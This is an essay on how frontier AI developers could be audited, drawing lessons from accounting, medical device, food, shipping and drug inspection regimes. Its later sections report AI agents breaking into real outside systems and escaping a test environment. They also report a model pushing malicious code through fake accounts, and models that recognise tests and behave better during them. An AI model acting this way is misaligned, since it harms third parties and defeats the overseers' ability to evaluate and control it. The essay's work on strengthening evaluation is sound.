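On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a power to demand their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

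### An agency close to the White House

The American centre has a different problem. The Associated Press reported that the centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

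In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the reports or the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is finding problems or whether anyone acts on them.

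In June the House science committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This firmer legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop a president from replacing its director.

### Remedies for AI

Money is the easiest shortage to fix. A levy of 0.1% on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $108 million a year, more than ten times what the American centre now gets. The levy would have to be compulsory, and the developers must not be able to choose which agency receives it, or the agency could end up like the Office of Thrift Supervision.

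Both governments already turn to outside experts. The British institute has advertised for a partner in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. In the United States, Scale AI has published a test of chemical risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But outside experts in this field often have ties to a developer. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

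The same small group of people also moves between government and the companies. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent in September by the chair of the House of Commons science committee, objects that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. It calls this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA does not test models, and the bank studies found little sign that moving between government and industry makes examiners lenient. But those studies covered thousands of banks, while an AI tester who hopes for a private job has only a few developers to choose from and so more reason not to offend any of them. An institute could change which developer each lead tester covers every couple of years, which would also help testers compare companies.

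None of this would have helped the British institute in September. It had people who could test Mythos 5.1, but no right to access the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. Even then, Britain might struggle to enforce such a law against an American company that the White House had asked to refuse, so the American government is best placed to guarantee access.

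## Who checks the auditors?

Governments that cannot recruit enough inspectors usually rely on private auditors, and must then check whether those auditors are any good. They can require accreditation before an auditor starts work, inspect some of its audits afterwards, and let people harmed by a bad audit sue the auditor. Supporters think these measures can make an auditor fear doing a bad audit more than losing a client.

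Sceptics expect oversight of auditors to add a second layer of paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that as auditing spread, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's control systems and records instead of its work. If an oversight body then checks only the auditor's records, it is two steps removed from the factory or the accounts.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

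The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, is the best-studied body of its kind. In 2025 it inspected more than 200 audit firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech by a PCAOB board member.

Inspectors mostly choose the audits they think are most likely to have gone wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors picked 48 for their risk and 12 at random. A team that studies current problems, such as audit work sent to offshore centres, picked the other four. The inspectors read only part of each file. They looked at revenue in 51 of the Deloitte audits but at goodwill and similar assets in only 15.

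A deficiency is serious, or "Part I.A", if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Three of Deloitte's audits had such deficiencies. In one, Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue.

Such a finding does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors often cannot tell whether they were, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public statements but no direct access to the company's managers or books. Some inspections do lead a company to correct its accounts, but none of Deloitte's three did. The PCAOB mainly checks whether the auditor's file supports the opinion, so the sceptics are partly right about it.

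The law also keeps part of each report secret. Criticisms of a firm's quality control, its system for making sure its staff do good audits, become public only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) published criticisms of one firm for this reason in March.

### Why the deficiency rates fell

The table shows the share of inspected audits at the six largest firms that had a serious deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

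| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The share of their inspected audits with faults fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. The share was much higher for audits of brokerage firms, at 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

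EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions the Big Four's improvement. It calculates that chance alone would produce it about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. A firm can contest a draft report before the board approves it and can then appeal to the SEC, and the post suggests that some firms may have got findings removed this way. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, and the PCAOB did not publish a study explaining the improvement, as it had the year before.

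The blog describes this as speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential. The rates at all six firms had also started to fall before the SEC replaced most of the board, so leniency by the new members cannot explain the whole decline.

The figures could also change because inspectors chose different audits, which is why the PCAOB warns against comparing years. All of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 were among those inspectors had picked for risk. None of the 24 audits picked at random in those years had a serious deficiency. This is encouraging, but if 10% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would still include no deficient ones about 8% of the time. With a larger random sample, the PCAOB could measure whether audits are improving.

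### Do inspections improve audits?

Some governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, even when those firms audit companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used these refusals to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed measurably before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the blocked countries already had worse auditors. The difference also appeared in countries with their own audit regulator.

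Evidence from within the United States is similar. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors reported fewer and fewer failures of internal control, while more companies with a clean opinion on their controls turned out to have misstated their accounts. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine audits of internal control more closely. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tracked how each audit firm responded. Firms that received more criticism later gave more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts were in fact misstated. If the firms had only become more cautious, the extra adverse opinions might have gone mainly to companies whose accounts were correct. Audit fees also rose, probably because the firms were doing more work.

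A third study, *The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* (2016), links more frequent inspections to more rigorous decisions at small and midsize audit firms. This evidence is weaker because the PCAOB inspects firms more often if they have more clients, and those firms may differ in other ways.

None of these studies used random assignment, and all measure audit quality indirectly. DeFond and Lennox note that most earlier research found little benefit for American audits. Auditors also often complain that inspectors punish reasonable differences of judgement. Still, the foreign comparison is hard to explain if inspections only add paperwork.

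### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board's 2026 budget fell to $362.1 million and that it would employ fewer people.

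The PCAOB does not depend on audit firms for money, but it was exposed to pressure from the SEC, which controls its budget and appointments. An overseer of AI auditors would be similarly exposed if one government body controlled both.

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent more than four decades in the audit profession. He wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and use individual files mainly to check whether those systems work. He argues in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that the present sample of files is too small and unrepresentative to judge a whole firm. He points out that some people at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew the right accounting answer, but the firm did not make sure it prevailed.

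This is a reasonable diagnosis of Andersen, but the remedy would move inspectors further from the audits, the tendency Power criticised. The board member who gave the other speech supports more attention to quality control but warns that reviews of individual audits may have done the most to improve them. DeFond and Lennox's results support that caution, since the firms in their study were responding to faults that inspectors had found in particular audits. In June the board also proposed to drop a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Inspectors would then rely more on the firms' quality control systems while those systems received less outside scrutiny.

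### The breast implants that passed 13 checks

In the European Union, most medical devices that carry more than a low risk need approval from a private organisation called a notified body. A member state authorises the notified body, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

PIP sold nearly a million implants filled with substandard gel between 2001 and 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and 2010 and never reported a breach. PIP usually knew when the auditors were coming, so its staff could hide the industrial silicone and prepare false records. In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French state inspectors arrived without warning and found the unapproved material.

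TÜV insisted that the fraud was "undetectable" (AFP, 2018). French judges disagreed, because PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing accounts that showed this, according to a summary of the French case published by the Court of Justice of the European Union. They would only have needed to compare the gel purchases with the number of implants.

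PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence. Because the company was bankrupt, many victims sued the certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the claim of Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient who had brought the case.

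French victims did better. In 2021 an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). France's highest court confirmed the company's responsibility in May 2023, 13 years after the fraud came to light. Courts were still settling individual claims in 2024, when one awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). These amounts are large enough to worry a certifier, but a manager who approves a weak audit may retire long before a court decides who was at fault.

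### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

The European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning. The recommendation, which Lexaris reproduces, had to explain how to arrange these visits because notified bodies had no established practice of making them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years. Before the scandal, a notified body could look for a lenient national authority, much as a manufacturer could look for a lenient notified body. The regulation required every notified body to apply for authorisation again, with experts from the Commission and other countries joining the national authority in assessing it.

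The new assessments took years. When the regulation took full effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had authorisation, down from more than 50 under the old rules a few years earlier. Manufacturers waited a year or more for certificates, and hospitals feared that useful devices would disappear. In 2023 the EU gave makers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk, to obtain new certificates. By 2025 the number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50, and that December the Commission proposed simpler rules.

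### Top marks before two fatal outbreaks

American food companies often ask their suppliers for a private safety audit. In 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated a plant of the Peanut Corporation of America "superior". The peanut company had paid for the audit and knew the date in advance. Salmonella in its peanut products killed nine people that winter and the following spring. Nestlé, a buyer that would suffer if its auditors missed something, had sent its own staff to two of the company's plants in earlier years and decided both times not to buy from it.

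In July 2011 an auditor working for a subcontractor of Primus Labs gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 for food safety. Within weeks, listeria on the farm's melons had started an outbreak that killed 33 people. The auditor had recorded that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but the scoring system did not deduct points for this. Checking his paperwork would have revealed little, because the standard was poor and he had largely followed it.

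Congress had already passed a food safety law in January 2011, partly because of the peanut outbreak. Under it, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit private auditors. The auditors must arrive unannounced and tell the FDA immediately about serious dangers. If food that an auditor has certified causes a serious outbreak, the FDA must withdraw the auditor's accreditation unless an investigation shows that the auditor met the requirements. These are sensible remedies for what went wrong at the peanut plant, but the scheme covers only foreign suppliers and is mostly voluntary, so it would not have applied to either American company.

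### How ports grade the certifiers of ships

A ship must follow the safety rules of the country whose flag it flies. Many of these countries have few inspectors of their own and authorise classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register or Bureau Veritas, to survey ships and issue certificates on their behalf. The shipowner chooses the society and pays for its surveys, and some owners have moved to a more lenient one to avoid repairs. The leading societies have now agreed to make owners complete overdue repairs before switching between them.

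Ports provide a second check. Under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum, European countries and Canada carry out roughly 17,000 inspections of visiting ships a year and detain about 4% of the ships. When inspectors detain a ship, they also decide whether its classification society should have found the fault. If a beam has been rusting for years, for example, the last surveyor probably missed the rust or ignored it. The Paris Memorandum publishes a yearly table that ranks the societies by such failures.

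If a society ranks poorly, ports inspect its customers' ships more often, and delays are expensive. An owner who hires a lenient society may therefore lose more from delays than he saves on repairs. This largely removes the usual reason to hire a lenient auditor, while still letting the owner choose.

The system still misses some problems. A port inspection usually lasts only hours, and inspectors rarely see inside a loaded tank. The worst societies also tend to certify older ships that avoid ports with strict inspections. Lawsuits are an unreliable supplement. French courts held the Italian society RINA partly responsible for the Erika disaster, in which an oil tanker broke up off Brittany in 1999. But Spain lost its US lawsuit against the American Bureau of Shipping over a similar disaster, the sinking of the Prestige in 2002.

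### Laboratories that lost their recognition

In May 2025 the FCC, the US radio regulator, adopted a rule that it will not recognise, on security grounds, laboratories and certification bodies owned or controlled by a foreign adversary's government or by a company on certain US security lists. In September it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories with links to the Chinese government.

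The rule shows how quickly a regulator can act when it has a clear power to remove auditors. But the FCC did not have to show that any of these laboratories had reported a false measurement. An ownership rule can exclude an honest laboratory and will miss a dishonest one with acceptable owners, so the FCC still needs repeat tests to find wrong results. A similar rule for AI would be easy to apply, for instance to an evaluator partly owned by a developer with a large share, but it would not test the evaluator's competence either.

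### Why some schemes caught bad auditors

| Scheme | Who repeats the check | Published record of each auditor | Consequence of a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | PCAOB inspectors, from the audit file | Yes, but much criticism of quality control stays secret | Fines or a ban; investors can sue |
| Medical devices before 2010 | Nobody regularly | No | Authorities rarely withdrew authorisation; liability was unclear |
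| US food audits before 2011 | A few careful buyers | No | Mostly lost business |
| Ships | Port inspectors, on the ship | Yes | More inspections for the auditor's clients; possible loss of authorisation |
| Radio devices | Certification bodies and the FCC, on the device | No general ranking | Loss of recognition |

In the clearest cases, someone exposed bad audits by examining the product or site again. French inspectors did this at PIP, Nestlé's staff did it at the peanut company, and engineers did it in Gujarat by repeating pollution measurements. Port inspectors do it every day. The PCAOB's work suggests that checking audit files also helps, but mainly by making auditors collect more evidence.

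Publishing the results has less effect if readers have no reason to act on them. DeFond and Lennox cite research that found little evidence that American companies leave an audit firm after a critical PCAOB report. Many managers may not mind a lenient auditor. Shipowners, by contrast, pay attention to the published rankings because a low ranking means more inspections of their ships.

The power to remove an auditor is also weaker in a concentrated market. The PCAOB could hardly ban one of the Big Four, because too few firms could take over its clients. It can credibly threaten to ban a small firm, but the largest companies do not use small firms. Liability has a different limit in AI, because several of the best evaluators are small non-profits that a single award on the scale of those against TÜV could bankrupt. They would need insurance or a cap on damages, and either would make the threat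 of a lawsuit a weaker deterrent.

### A standards board for AI audits

The food audits show what can happen when an auditor follows a poor standard. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, think fixed standards would be particularly harmful in AI. Different organisations are producing inconsistent standards, and most will soon be out of date. Within about a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create pictures. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Audits that covered only a chatbot's answers had not tested for that ability.

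Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent board that would keep revising the methods for auditing AI. Its audits would cover how a company collects data, trains its models and monitors them after release, and whether its staff take safety seriously. The public and people harmed by AI would have a say in the standards, alongside developers and auditors.

A board that could revise its methods quickly might have closed a gap like the one in the melon farm's scoring system. But constant revision makes it harder to discipline auditors. The PCAOB can show that a firm broke a written standard in force when it signed the audit. An AI auditor could often reply that the standard was new or unclear, or that another expert would have used a different test.

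A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows what makes an AI auditor competent. Accountants have examinations and decades of cases to learn from, and a testing laboratory can prove its skill by measuring a sample whose true value is known. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities. That would prevent an expert in company governance from certifying biological safeguards, but somebody would still have to decide who deserves each endorsement. The obvious judges are the few hundred people who already do this work, and they might favour their own methods.

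A board could instead accredit the candidates who find planted flaws. Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. California, which is setting up a registry of AI auditors, could use such tests to decide whom to admit. Passing would not prove that an auditor could find a flaw nobody had thought of, so accreditation should expire soon and the board should keep changing the test.

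The board would also have to check real audits, and there will not be many. If five auditors shared 20 major models a year, each would audit four. If one of them missed a serious fault in a quarter of its audits, the board would have a 32% chance of finding no mistakes by that auditor in a year, even if it repeated every audit perfectly. The board could learn faster by comparing the hundreds of separate test results within each audit, much as the engineers in Gujarat compared individual pollution readings. For this it would need its own access to the models, because the auditor's file would contain only the tests the auditor had chosen to run.

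## What auditors may see, and what they measure it against

An auditor of a frontier model sees what the developer agrees to show, and often judges it against rules that the developer wrote. Researchers disagree about whether such an audit can be useful. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can start now if they get deep access to non-public information and state openly what they took on trust. Cotra, who works at METR, is more doubtful. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She wants outsiders to produce and publish much more evidence first.

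A state inspector could demand the documents by law, but would still need a standard to compare them with.

### Drug factories that knew the inspector was coming

FDA inspectors usually visit American drug factories without warning. In December 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told lawmakers that for years they had given most foreign factories notice, often up to 12 weeks. Some inspectors also had to rely on translators the factory supplied. The FDA could not say how many of its foreign inspections were unannounced, so it could not easily tell what difference the notice made.

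The FDA's office in India had already tried short-notice inspections in a pilot program. In *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban describes a January 2014 visit to a Toansa plant owned by Ranbaxy, a maker of generic drugs. The inspectors came on a Sunday, a day before the plant expected them, and found laboratory staff backdating documents. A notebook listed the records they still had to fabricate. According to Eban, the share of Indian inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60% during the pilot. The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 without a public explanation.

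Surprise was probably not the only cause of the increase, because the FDA had also begun to look harder for falsified data. A fair test would compare similar factories that did and did not get advance notice. In 2022, when the FDA was planning new pilots in India and China, the Government Accountability Office recommended designing them carefully enough to draw conclusions about the effect of surprise. Congress ordered a pilot that December.

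In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more of its foreign inspections unannounced. It said its inspectors found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign factories had time to prepare. But the agency also needs enough inspectors. The Government Accountability Office reported in November 2024 that the FDA did over a third fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019, largely because of vacancies.

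An AI developer usually knows when its evaluators will start, since it sends them the model. An auditor with standing access could instead pick a past day at random and ask for every record of how staff used a certain model that day, which would leave the developer little time to tidy the records.

### What auditors learn from staff

Inspectors need to know where to look, even when they arrive unannounced. The FDA learned of Ranbaxy's false data from Dinesh Thakur, a former employee who contacted the agency in 2005. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $500 million.

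Employees often find what auditors miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The study covers only frauds that were exposed, but the gap suggests that rewards make a considerable difference.

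Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have also been able to report honest mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Inspectors cannot use voluntary reports to measure how common a problem is, but they can learn about near misses that no accident investigation would cover.

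A company may also discover incidents while it prepares for an outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR's review, the company noticed a set that the search had missed. In that set Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, which it might not have found without the review.

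### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff will tell an auditor less if they think they could be fired for it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details.

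OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not describe the violations. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

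Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with auditors, because they do not know exactly what the three did wrong. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement.

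Nuclear regulation is clearer on this, as an American operator may not punish a worker for giving safety information to the NRC. California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but its 2025 text does not mention private evaluators. Until a law covers disclosures to them, the contract between the developer and the auditor could state which employees may talk to the auditor, what they may discuss, and who settles disputes over disclosure.

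### Cars that recognised the test

Good access is still not enough if the product behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected when a car was probably in an official emissions test. The pollution controls worked properly during the test and much less well on the road.

Outsiders exposed this by measuring exhaust in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 drove three diesel cars around California with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after California's regulators had repeated the measurements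 and the authorities had threatened not to approve its new models.

Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory emissions test, so a more honest or better-paid laboratory would not have caught the company. The European Union has since added a road test.

### Models that say they are being tested

A language model needs no special software to behave differently in a test, because it may detect clues such as an implausible story or a target that is suspiciously easy to attack. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. The institute later repeated the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often produced text saying that they were being tested.

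XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. The attack rate alone cannot settle this, since it would be lower in either case.

If a model does nothing dangerous in 500 tests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.6% of similar situations. But if the model recognised 450 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 50 are informative, and that limit rises to almost 6%. The auditor may not know which 50 they are, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

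Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner, whereas a model that suspects it is being tested could also look worse than it is. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude might have left the systems alone if it had believed they were real. This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, because its attack rate did not fall when the institute told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

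METR (2026) warned in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of its alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Studying what the model does in real work is the closest equivalent to driving the car on a real road. An auditor could examine a random sample of a developer's internal logs, with private details removed, or insert a test into an ordinary task so that the model has few clues that it is being tested. With white-box access, the auditor can also alter the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved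 somewhat more often. Such experiments help auditors estimate how much test awareness improves a result, although they may also affect the model in other ways.

### Audits without an agreed limit

The law set a limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, so the engineers in California could say that the Volkswagens failed. Other high-risk industries also have numerical standards, though some are harder to check.

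| Field | Limit or goal | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel cars (US, at the time) | 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile | Environmental regulator |
| Airliners | A failure that would destroy the aircraft: about one in a billion flight hours | Aviation regulators |
| Nuclear reactors (US) | Serious damage to the core: about one in 10,000 reactor-years | NRC |
| Frontier AI models | No common figure for acceptable risk | Often the developer |

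Nobody can watch an airliner for a billion hours, so engineers estimate its risk from the failure rates of its parts. The estimate may be wrong, as Boeing's was for MCAS, but an auditor can compare it with a limit that the manufacturer did not choose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic AI risk partly by the harm involved, which must be more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on how probable such an event may be before a developer has to stop.

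Without a common standard, auditors can check whether a company follows its own policy, but a company can pass that check by promising very little. Suppose one developer promises to have outside biologists test every model before its staff use it, and does so for nine models out of ten. A second promises to "consider biological risks where appropriate" and holds a short meeting about each model. The first fails its audit and the second passes, though the first has done far more. If customers or courts treat the result as a mark of safety, the first developer has a reason to weaken its promises before the next audit.

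Developers do rewrite their policies. Anthropic's August risk report describes changes to two of its thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, has criticised the company for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the change was necessary for flexibility.

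It is reasonable to let developers change a threshold, because the first version may measure the wrong thing. For a year after any change, an auditor could judge each model under both the old threshold and the new one, so that readers can see whether a developer passed only because of the change. The auditor should also say whether the policy itself is adequate, because a compliance check doesn't cover that.

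### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has made this broader kind of judgement several times. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

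The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, dealt with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. A more capable future model would lack the main protection that the reviewers relied on.

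Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic, and could not have corrected the mistake alone.

For METR's next assessment, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic began in October to give a METR team much greater access, similar to an employee's. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence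 it could and could not discuss.

The auditor's greater access thus did not give the public more evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts could differ.

Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should avoid this position where they can. If they publish their evidence, other developers can copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry can join the debate about standards. Readers can also tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly. She accepts that trade secrets make full openness impossible. Brundage and colleagues suggest using a second auditor to test audits, and that auditor could at least check METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

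Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

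METR's reviews are too critical to suggest a captive auditor. Gyges is right about authority, though, since a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, raises the same doubt in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), published in the online law and policy journal Just Security. She asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Aswad has served on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post. Meta has agreed to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, whereas METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

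### How often to repeat an audit

The METR review published on November 5 covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. That 113-day lag is about the usual gap between a developer's major releases, so a newer model may already be out by the time an audit is published.

One option is to audit every release. This makes it clear what the auditor should examine, but it creates pressure to finish before the launch and can miss models that the company uses only internally. METR (2026) found in its June progress report that regular assessments of the whole company looked more promising. It had tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed all four companies over the same period, from February 16 to March 16, for the risk that AI agents inside the company might escape its control.

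Examining every company over the same period makes them easier to compare. But companies that know the dates in advance can postpone a risky experiment until the period is over, much as a drug factory can clean up before an announced visit. The auditor could prevent this by choosing the dates afterwards, provided the companies have to keep their records. Even with two or three full assessments a year, the auditor would need to make extra checks after releases and incidents, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

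Only software can monitor everything between assessments. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts.

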